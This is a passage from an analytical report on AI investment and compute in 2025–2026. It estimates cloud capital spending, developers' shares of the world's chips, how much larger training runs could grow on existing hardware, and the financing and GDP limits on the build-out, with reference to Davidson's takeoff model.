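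Some of this money is not spent on AI, and many other companies also invest in AI. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) adjusts for both. It adds private companies and companies outside the US. For the large American cloud companies, it counts only spending above the 2022 level, assuming that AI accounts for nearly all of the increase since then. This gives about $1 trillion of AI investment worldwide in 2026, including $581 billion in the US. Two other methods, one using the profits of companies that supply the build-out and the other government and trade data, gave similar totals.

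By this measure, AI investment in 2026 equals 0.9% of world GDP and 1.8% of US GDP. Epoch AI's figure of about 3% of US GDP is higher because it compares worldwide investment with US output alone. Goldman Sachs also estimates that AI investment since 2022 will total about $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, so more than half of it would come in 2026.

### Why capital spending says little about training runs

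At the A100 rental price of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1.4 billion, or about a third of 1% of what the four companies invested in 2025. Newer chips would make it cheaper. The companies could have invested half as much and still bought far more chips than such a run needs.

They use most of their capacity for other work. Alphabet has said that about half of its AI computing power goes to its cloud business, which rents it out and runs Google's models for corporate customers. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and ads people see. Amazon's total includes spending on its shops and deliveries. Of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026, $51 billion went to its cloud division.

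AI infrastructure spending also covers more than chips. Alphabet spent 65% of its infrastructure budget that quarter on servers and networking equipment, and 35% on data centres. Some of the industry's money goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity, or to maintaining existing systems (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). A company can therefore spend a record amount in a year when it adds little computing power, then add a lot the next year.

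Higher prices can raise spending without adding any compute. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip, rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components at the start of 2024 to 63% by May 2026. Some of that increase may come from putting more memory in each chip, but any part that comes from higher memory prices adds no compute. When chips improve, compute can grow faster than spending. Epoch AI, which tracks data-centre investment in US official statistics, notes that the dollar figures understate growth in real investment in computing equipment, because quality has improved, and overstate growth in construction, because building costs have risen.

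Replacing old chips has been a minor expense so far. Alphabet expects servers to last about six years, so those wearing out in 2026 were bought before the boom, when companies bought far fewer. The world's AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year. Replacement will matter much more if spending levels off. Servers bought in 2026 would wear out around 2032, and replacing them would take a large part of a flat budget.

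### Is growth already slowing?

Growth in spending on AI chips slowed sharply in 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly figures, in 2025 dollars, add up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Spending tripled in 2024 and rose by 63% in 2025.

| Growth on the year before | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | ×3.1 | ×1.6 | – | – |
| Chip performance per dollar | ×1.23 | ×1.91 | – | – |
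| Computing power of chips bought | ×3.8 | ×3.1 | – | – |
| Capital spending, four cloud companies | about ×1.7 | ×1.6 | ×1.8 (company forecasts) | ×1.4 (if it reaches $1 trillion) |
| OpenAI's data-centre power at year-end | ×3.0 | ×3.2 | ×2.6–3.2 (outside forecasts) | ×2.0–2.4 (if it reaches 12 gigawatts) |

Growth in the amount of computing power purchased slowed much less than growth in spending, because buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of Nvidia chips. Performance per dollar had been almost flat until the middle of 2024, then nearly doubled in a year. If it had improved by its average of 49% a year instead, buyers would have purchased 2.4 times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, rather than 3.1 times as much.

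However, comparing with 2024 makes the change look larger. Nvidia's AI sales had jumped more than fourfold in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT, and purchases were still climbing quickly at the end of that year. The cloud companies' capital spending had no such jump. It has grown fairly steadily, by about 70% a year, and their forecasts for 2026 imply growth of 76–80%.

The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so their forecasts leave $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. This probably does not mean that spending has peaked. The fourth quarter could easily be higher, because Amazon forecasts its cash spending, while Fitzgerald's totals include finance leases, which are long leases that work much like purchases.

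The companies have not yet given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely, which would be growth of 35–39%, about half the 2026 rate. Goldman Sachs projects a sharper slowdown, with AI investment rising from 0.9% of world GDP in 2026 to 1.3% in 2027, and then only to 1.4% in 2028.

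Forecasts like these have tended to be too low. The companies' plans for 2026 rose by about 14% between January and October, and Goldman Sachs strategists consider the usual estimates for 2027 too cautious. But even if the 2027 total were 14% above $1 trillion, growth would be only about 56%. It therefore looks more likely than not that growth will slow in 2027, though spending would still grow many times faster than the economy.

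The developers have slowed less. OpenAI forecasts internally that it will have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2025, compared with threefold a year before. Growth in the computing power of the largest single data centre may also slow. Epoch AI finds that this has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The largest now, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be growth of about 2.2-fold a year, unless another company builds something bigger first.

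### Davidson's forecast and the outcome

The original online version of Davidson's model had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). An early 2025 update replaced this with Epoch AI's measurements, which showed training compute growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms improving about threefold. Together these meant effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, or 1.1 OOMs. That change alone moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

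Extending the past trend would have given a better forecast. Davidson's figures for the decade before 2023 add up to 1 OOM a year, so the model went wrong by starting from a much slower rate. The toy model, at 0.64 OOMs a year during the ramp, came closer, and its separate rates let us see where the error lies.

| Growth in OOMs a year | Toy model, during the ramp | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars spent on the largest run | 0.41 | 0.54 |
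| FLOP per dollar | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | 0.64 | 1.19 |

Algorithms account for almost two thirds of the difference and spending for about a quarter. With Ho and colleagues' estimate of sixfold algorithmic progress, the measured total would be about 1.5 OOMs a year, and algorithms would account for even more of the difference. Davidson's guess about spending on the largest run was fairly accurate, but he greatly underestimated growth in spending on the world's total supply of chips, which tripled in 2024.

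Faster growth shortens the crossing from partial to full automation. At the measured rates, crossing a 4-OOM gap takes 3.4 years if spending keeps growing throughout and 6.2 years if spending is flat but algorithms improve as quickly as before. The spending ramp can therefore save at most 2.8 years, compared with 4.3 in the toy model. Its relative effect hardly changes, since the crossing takes 1.8 times as long with flat spending, compared with 1.75 times in the toy model.

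The measured growth rates may already be out of date for the largest training runs. If no run has exceeded 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP since July 2025, the effective compute of the largest runs has since grown only through better algorithms, by a factor of three to six a year. That would still be faster than the 2.5-fold growth in Davidson's original model.

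## How much larger could training runs become on the chips that exist?

No known training run since July 2025 has been larger than Grok 4's, but the leading developers now have several times as many chips as they had then. A developer could therefore train a much larger model on existing chips. It could outbid other users for a larger share of the world's chips, and it could devote more of the chips it already has to a single run. Both options add to the headroom for larger runs, which a fast crossing depends on.

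### The developers' share of the world's chips

The estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025 is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. Epoch AI put their combined fleet at under 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of that year. The OpenAI figure is the most reliable, because the company disclosed how much electrical power its data centres could supply. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives an example of how it converts power into chip counts. In the example, OpenAI adds 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sells a million H100s, which need 1,500 watts each, and a million A100s, which need 1,000. H100s account for 60% of the power needed by all the chips sold, so Epoch AI would credit OpenAI with 60 megawatts of H100s and 40 of A100s, or 40,000 chips of each type.

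If OpenAI's figure includes cooling and other overheads, the estimate could be up to 30% too high. But the estimate fits OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16 billion, which works out at roughly $2 per H100-equivalent hour. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker and partly contradictory. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at over 70% of OpenAI's, while press reports put its cloud bill at just over 40% of OpenAI's. This could be because Anthropic added most of its chips late in the year. It also uses many Amazon chips, which are cheap but need more power for the same work.

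The world total of working chips is uncertain because chips take time to install. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were working, and the three companies had a little over 20% of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were working and their share was about 30%. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. That supports the larger total, although some chipmakers record a sale before the chips reach the data centre.

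Epoch AI published more detailed estimates in September 2026 that also cover the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta. The last column compares these estimates with the 16 million.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of working chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
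| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five had about 38% of the world's working AI chips, or about half if installation takes six months. Smaller developers, companies running open models, and systems for video, biology and recommendations probably used much of the rest.

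The leaders' share of the world's computing power is rising. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% share that grows by a third each year. It doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% in five. If the combined share of all five developers grew at that pace from 38%, they would need every chip in the world in less than three and a half years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as total chip production. To keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a level already close to $1 trillion.

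Long-term contracts tie up many of the other chips, but a developer with enough money can still get access to some of them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. But a developer whose stock of chips grows a third faster than the world's adds only 0.12 OOMs a year to its share, compared with the 0.31 OOMs a year that Davidson's toy model assumes for the largest run. To match that rate, developers would have to concentrate their own chips on fewer, larger runs.

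### An estimate of the headroom

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at its peak. One million of them, working at 40% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, would perform

10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is about 30 times a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and six times Grok 4's run. Most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of chips. The last two rows assume that OpenAI's fleet quadrupled again in 2026, as outside forecasts of its power capacity suggest, and that the world's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold, the annual growth in computing capacity Epoch AI reported in November.

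| Chips used for 90 days | H100 equivalents | FLOP | Compared with Grok 4 | OOMs above Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very large data centre | 1 million | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | ×6 | 0.8 |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | ×11 | 1.0 |
| All working AI chips, end of 2025 | 16 million | 5.0 × 10²⁸ | ×100 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI's fleet, end of 2026 | 7 million | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | ×44 | 1.6 |
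| All working AI chips, end of 2026 | 42 million | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | ×260 | 2.4 |

These figures could easily be off by a factor of two. H100s are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here, so a developer that trained in 8-bit could do up to twice as much computation. A run that achieved only 20% of peak speed would do half as much.

No developer is likely to get all the world's chips. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson guessed that the realistic maximum for one run was a tenth of what the world's chips could do in a year, for example 30% of the chips for four months. Again assuming 40% of peak speed, the chips working at the end of 2025 would give such a run 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 1.6 OOMs more than Grok 4. The larger stock of late 2026 would give about 2 OOMs more than Grok 4. In a study of whether scaling can continue to 2030, Epoch AI assumed that one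 company could get 10% to 40% of the available supply for a run of two to nine months. Applied to the 2025 stock, those assumptions give a range of 0.8 to 2.1 OOMs.

Developers could get most of this increase from chips they already have, so how they divide those chips matters more than how soon they run out of other companies' chips to acquire. Of the 1.6 OOMs, OpenAI could get about 1.0 by putting its whole 2025 fleet on one run for 90 days. Raising its share of the world's chips from 11% to 30% would add only about 0.4, and the longer run would add the small remainder.

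In 2023, Davidson estimated that training runs could grow by 3–4 OOMs on existing chips. He based this on a rough count of the world's chips by Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Lohn put their output at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year counting only separate graphics chips, and 2 × 10²⁹ including the slower processors in phones and other devices. A tenth of that output would be 1,000 to 10,000 times the compute used for Google's PaLM, the largest published run as of mid-2022, at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Davidson expected the stock of chips to grow fivefold by 2030 and spending on the largest run to grow 400-fold, from $10 million to $4 billion. Spending would then outpace the stock of chips by about 2 OOMs, leaving room for runs to grow by another 1–2.

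Davidson counted the chips at full speed. On that basis, the headroom at the end of 2025 was 2.0 OOMs, already within the range he gave for 2030. The largest run had grown 250-fold since PaLM, but growth in the stock of AI chips, to 25 times Lohn's figure for graphics chips, offset much of that. If no run since has been larger than Grok 4's, the headroom has widened again, to about 2.4 OOMs on the same basis.

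That condition may be false, because developers now publish little about their largest models. If someone has already done a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the size the old trend would have reached by December 2026, then the headroom at 40% of peak speed is about 1 OOM instead of 2. In the toy model, crossing 4 OOMs would then take nearly two years longer.

### Experiments and customers

A developer that used all its chips for one training run would have to stop its other research and stop serving customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and running models for customers. If it had used the research half for a single 90-day run, that run would have had about five times the training compute of Grok 4.

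Even the research half goes mostly to experiments and other work besides final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research compute with the cost of training the models they released.

| Company | Research compute spending | Period | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
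| MiniMax | $141 million | Late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu had to estimate the training runs' FLOP, chip efficiency and rental price, so the percentages are rough. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training cost, and without it the company's share falls to about 12%. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a long run does.

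OpenAI could have made its final training runs five times larger in 2024 by raising the runs' share of its research compute from about 10% to 50%. That would have added 0.7 OOMs without any new chips, but the rest of its research would have lost nearly half its compute.

Customers are also asking for more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write) the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce. Those chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The estimate assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. It uses the time the chips need for arithmetic or the time they need to move data through memory, whichever is longer, and adjusts the result to match 111 measured runs.

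The chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if it contained 128,000, as long coding sessions can. This capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold, judging by the number of tokens that Google and other providers processed. Epoch AI estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as much as engineers at Apple or Meta, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. With very long requests, the chips might not meet this demand.

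The demand figures are weak evidence. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens come from large models, and falling prices encouraged some of the growth. Serving has also become more efficient. Epoch AI later found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much of this work. That is faster than the May estimate but less than half the growth in demand.

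Suppose OpenAI uses half its fleet to serve customers. If the fleet grows fourfold in a year and each chip serves 1.8 times as many tokens, half the fleet can then serve about seven times as many tokens as before. If demand grows tenfold, customers' share of the fleet rises to about 70%. The compute left for research still more than doubles, because the whole fleet is four times as large. After a second year like that, customers would need almost the whole fleet.

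Developers will raise prices or ration access before that happens, and some already have. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Anthropic made subscribers' allowances run out faster at busy times, and OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as the number of developers using its coding assistant reached 4 million a week. But serving customers doesn't necessarily crowd out research, which still took most of Anthropic's compute budget in the first half of 2026.

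### Networks, data and time

A developer with enough free chips might still be unable to combine them in one run. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and when more of them share the work, each does less arithmetic between exchanges. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated that delays from these exchanges start to waste a significant part of the chips' time at around 10²⁸ FLOP in a three-month run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the limit for an efficient three-month run at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with the technology of the time. These limits are 1.3 and 1.6 OOMs above Grok 4's training compute. Unless networks have improved, they would therefore limit the size of a three-month run in late 2026 before a shortage of chips did.

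The chips are also in different places. A run confined to one site with a million H100 equivalents could use only 0.8 OOMs more compute than Grok 4 did, and Epoch AI expects no data centre to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Developers can link several campuses, but they have shown this to work only for runs below the frontier. A run at one site may also be smaller than the site allows, because the owner may not use all the chips as one cluster.

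A larger training run usually needs more data, because developers tend to increase model size and data together. If both grow by the same factor, a run with 40 times as much compute needs about six times as much data. Reinforcement learning needs suitable problems and reliable ways to grade the answers, which may be harder to scale up than text.

Running for longer avoids some of the networking problems, but when fleets and algorithms are improving quickly, a developer can get more effective compute by starting later and running for less time. Suppose a developer's fleet doubles every six months and its algorithms become three times as efficient every year. A nine-month run on today's fleet gives three times as much effective compute as a three-month run. If the developer waits six months before starting a three-month run, its fleet will be twice as large and its algorithms 1.7 times as efficient.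 The later run will finish on the same day as the nine-month run and give about 3.5 times as much effective compute as a three-month run started today.

Once the fleet's growth slows to 50% a year, waiting gives only about 2.1 times as much compute, so the nine-month run is the better choice. A slowdown in chip growth would therefore encourage longer runs, which could add up to half an OOM just as the other sources of growth weakened.

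### Why developers leave the room unused

At 40% of peak speed, Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025 could have completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two and a half days. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic's count for its 2026 models includes reinforcement learning, so the low figure does not come from leaving out a stage of training. Vladimir Nesov replies that the statement covers only most of the models, and that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more compute.

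Runs this small may leave room for a sudden scale-up. A developer that found a method it trusted could move chips from experiments to training within weeks, and the largest run could grow tenfold without a larger budget. But developers may also have considered larger runs and decided that their compute was more useful elsewhere. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI thinks that competition left OpenAI too little time for a larger run, and that OpenAI had not yet learned how to scale up the later stages of training productively. Epoch expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5.

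The value of experiments does not seem enough to explain why labs don't use more of their chips for a single training run. If algorithms improve threefold a year, stopping all experiments for 90 days would forgo at most a 1.3-fold gain in efficiency. A 90-day run on half of OpenAI's 2025 fleet would have used five times as much compute as Grok 4's training run, which is a much larger gain in effective compute.

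That comparison leaves out the risk that the run fails and the cost of using the model afterwards. A larger model needs more computing for every token, so a shortage of serving capacity discourages large runs in two ways. Training competes with serving for the same chips, and the resulting model is more expensive to sell. Smaller models that improve through better methods avoid both problems. On this view, existing chips could support larger runs, but developers will undertake them only when they expect a larger model to be worth much more per token.

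That could happen quite suddenly. Companies that already know what works should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's relatively high share of spending on final runs fits this, though Z.ai's does not. A developer that wanted a model mainly for its own research would also worry less about the cost of serving millions of customers. If AI becomes good enough at research to make such a model worthwhile, developers would gain the incentive to use the headroom during the crossing, when using it would shorten takeoff most.

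## How far can spending rise before revenue, borrowing and GDP limit it?

Companies pay for new chips first with cash from their existing businesses, then by borrowing and selling shares. Their lenders and shareholders eventually need AI to earn back its cost. Even very profitable AI projects have to compete for workers, materials and savings with everything else society could build. By late 2026 the largest technology companies had already spent more than the cash from their existing businesses could cover, and OpenAI was having trouble raising outside money.

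### Cash from existing businesses

In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, more than their operating cash flow (the cash a business takes in from customers after paying its bills) of $542.9 billion. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over after capital spending. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that capital spending had never before exceeded operating cash flow in records going back to 2011.

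Ehsan's figures for dividends and share buybacks imply that operating cash flow grew by about 29% over the year, while capital spending doubled. If all five companies raised no outside money in 2027, their capital spending could grow only about as fast as their cash flow, slowing from 0.30 OOMs a year to about 0.11. They have little left to cut elsewhere, because buybacks have already fallen by 83%, and ending all buybacks and dividends would pay for only about one more month of capital spending a year.

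Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have negative free cash flow, which is the cash left after capital spending. Alphabet's capital spending exceeded its operating cash flow by $9 billion in the third quarter, and it raised about $41 billion from share sales and debt. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* that Oracle was the first of the five companies to go negative and expects to be positive again in 2028. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over, but it expects its capital spending to rise from $39 billion to more than $50 billion in the next quarter. If its operating cash flow did not change, less than $8 billion would remain.

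Shareholders could still force companies to limit spending to their cash flow. On 30 October, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value, partly because of worries about AI spending, though a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel also contributed (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). However, Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan, told clients that investors care much more about earnings per share than about free cash flow. Accounting rules spread the cost of a server over several years, so a surge in spending reduces earnings only gradually. If cash flow were the limit, companies would plan to raise spending in 2027 no faster than their cash flow grows. Amazon and Alphabet have promised significant increases, with little sign that they are holding spending to that pace.

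### Borrowing and selling shares

The Bank of England expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), so companies with good credit ratings issue about $3.8 trillion of bonds a year in total.

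The table shows how long borrowing on that scale could support the build-out. Both cases start with capital spending of $750 billion and operating cash flow of $720 billion in 2026, close to the five companies' annual pace, and assume that cash flow keeps growing by 29% a year. In one case, capital spending grows by 77% a year, about the rate the four largest cloud companies planned for 2026. In the other, it grows by 40% a year, close to the outside forecasts for 2027.

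| Billions of dollars | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 930 | 1,200 | 1,550 |
| Capital spending, growing 40% a year | 1,050 | 1,470 | 2,060 |
| Shortfall | 120 | 270 | 510 |
| Shortfall as a share of the 2026 bond market | 3% | 7% | 13% |
| Capital spending, growing 77% a year | 1,330 | 2,350 | 4,160 |
| Shortfall | 400 | 1,150 | 2,610 |
| Shortfall as a share of the 2026 bond market | 10% | 30% | 69% |

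At 40% growth, the companies could probably borrow what they need for the rest of the decade. At 77% growth, five companies would need about 70% of the bond market by 2029. Actual borrowing would exceed these shortfalls, because companies also borrow to repay old debt and build up cash. Instead of borrowing themselves, they can also sell shares or lease buildings from someone else who borrows.

In December 2025 the Bank of England said that cloud companies were still paying for most AI investment with their own cash, but it expected outside money to cover about half of $5 trillion in spending over five years, as The Edge Singapore reported. By November 2026 it put the largest companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion, counting debts, leases, guarantees and orders, and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" (Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4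 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). The circularity matters for a spending forecast because companies such as Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic and also sell it computing, so a fall in Anthropic's sales would hurt both their investments and their cloud revenue.

Long contracts would delay a slowdown in spending. The five companies have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, including $1.3 trillion in leases that have not yet started, some of which last 30 years. Alphabet's commitments grew almost eightfold in a year. Some of the total is unrelated to data centres. Companies must keep paying for what they have signed even after investors lose enthusiasm, so a shortage of money should show up first in bond prices, share sales and new commitments, and perhaps a year or more later in capital spending.

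OpenAI already shows some of these signs. It expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. It has cut a funding round to $20 billion, which would cover less than six months of cash burn at the 2026 rate, and has given investors more time to decide. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Anthropic, by contrast, raised more than $100 billion when it listed its shares in November, enough to pay for about two and a half years of compute at its third-quarter rate. Investors still have plenty of money for AI, but they have become choosier about which companies they fund.

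### Revenue from AI

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% on the second quarter (Wheatley, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, 2026) and more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. Its annualised revenue was about $81 billion by the end of October. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue also grew by about half, to $10 billion. But its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its own projections, and its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

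OpenAI depends on investors much more than Anthropic does. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, about 60% of its revenue, and made an operating loss of only $567 million. OpenAI expects $35 billion of revenue in 2026 and plans to spend $50 billion on compute. Without outside money, OpenAI would have to cut its compute budget, while Anthropic would only have to keep its budget from growing faster than its revenue. Anthropic's revenue has lately grown much faster than its compute spending.

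Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to spend far more. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026)). The amount due by then averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than Anthropic's annualised revenue. OpenAI's commitments come to $750 billion through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). Its average commitment per year is three to four times its annualised revenue. To reach the $105 billion of revenue it forecasts for 2027, OpenAI's sales would have to average more than twice their November pace over the whole year.

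Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value every year. If investors also want a 10% return, each $1 trillion of equipment has to earn $350 billion a year: $250 billion to cover the lost value and $100 billion in profit. About $1.4 trillion of the $1.8 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects companies to have invested since 2022 would still have value at the end of 2026. The build-out as a whole would therefore have to earn nearly $500 billion a year after electricity, salaries and other running costs. If the equipment lasted six years, as Alphabet assumes for its servers, the figure would be closer to $400 billion.

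OpenAI and Anthropic together sell about $130 billion a year. Other companies also earn money from AI. Google's cloud revenue doubled over the year to $30.7 billion a quarter, and AI helps Meta choose advertisements. But AI revenue probably has to grow several times over just to pay for what companies have already built. That would take a year or two at Anthropic's growth rate, but it would never happen at OpenAI's growth rate in October and November.

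Wachter and Wachter reach a similar conclusion from the companies' accounts. They calculate that the five companies' planned spending makes sense only if AI becomes about 2.7 times as productive, and they warn that the companies risk bankruptcy if profits do not grow to match. Their model also suggests that higher interest rates would do little to slow spending, and that disappointing sales would do much more damage. In one version, AI raises the return that shareholders demand by about 3.5 percentage points. Because the equipment wears out so quickly, this increases its yearly cost by only a tenth, from 35 cents per dollar of equipment to 38.5 cents.

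Extrapolating revenue can give estimates that are too low or too high. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) noted that leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, which would bring it to $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. Revenue has grown even faster since then, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone now sell more than six times that $20 billion. But growth in every earlier technology industry has levelled off, as the forecast also pointed out. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, Anthropic warns in a filing that its growth may slow sharply.

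If revenue became the limit, developers would start cancelling or renegotiating compute contracts, and the price of renting a chip would fall as new capacity went unused. There is some early evidence of this. In December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, after rents had risen about 30% early in the year. A glut would discourage new construction, but lower rents would give developers more compute for the same money, which would help the largest training runs for a while.

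### The share of GDP

AI investment of $1 trillion a year, growing by 77% a year, would exceed a tenth of a $120 trillion world economy in a little over four years. The table gives the number of years for other shares and slower growth rates.

| Growth in AI investment | 2% of world GDP ($2.4 trillion) | 5% ($6 trillion) | 10% ($12 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% a year | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 40% a year | 2.6 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
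| 20% a year | 4.8 | 9.8 | 13.6 |

At any of these rates, total investment can rise by only about 0.8 OOMs before it reaches 5% of world GDP, and by 1.1 OOMs before it reaches 10%.

Earlier technology booms peaked at 2–5% of GDP, according to Goldman Sachs, which expects US AI investment to rise from 1.8% of GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028. Wachter and Wachter put the peak of the late-1990s telecoms boom at about 1.5%. They estimate that the five companies' capital spending will equal 2.4% of US GDP in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. These figures are higher than Goldman Sachs' because they include spending outside the US and on projects unrelated to AI. By either measure, AI spending is already a larger share of GDP than telecoms spending was at its peak, and at recent growth rates it would pass 5% of US GDP in less than two years.

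Governments have sometimes spent a much larger share of GDP on a single goal. US military spending exceeded a third of GDP at the height of the Second World War, when the government could ration materials and order factories to change what they made. The Apollo moon programme was much smaller, and NASA's entire budget stayed below 1% of GDP throughout the 1960s. A national AI project on Apollo's scale would therefore add less than private companies already spend, but a wartime effort could raise AI investment more than tenfold.

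After a private boom, AI spending might follow the pattern of US railways. Track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 164,000 in 1890, and kept growing until 1916. It grew by an average of 7.5% a year over the first 40 years, which is fast for an economy but slow compared with AI investment in 2026. Cars and motorways eventually replaced much of the track, but only decades later. So AI spending could stay high for a long time without continuing to add much growth.

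AI investment would probably strain other industries well before it reached a tenth of GDP. The five companies' capital spending already equals about 14% of all private investment in US buildings, equipment and software, up from 3% in 2022. If AI investment in the US reached a tenth of GDP and total investment did not change, AI would take more than half of the total. Builders, factories and power companies would compete with data centres for workers and credit, and interest rates would probably rise.

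Slower growth in total investment lengthens takeoff moderately. Suppose the largest training run uses a constant share of the world's chips, and hardware prices and algorithms keep improving at their recent measured rates. A 4-OOM gap then takes about 4.5 years to cross if total spending grows by 77% a year, 5.3 years at the 29% that cash flow alone would allow, and 6.0 years at 3%.

### Ceilings in forecasting models

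Forecasting models simplify all these limits into a single ceiling, and their ceilings differ widely.

| Model | Assumption or result | Compared with a $120 trillion economy | Compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Spending on the largest run grows 3% a year after about $200 billion | 0.2% | 200 times the largest known run |
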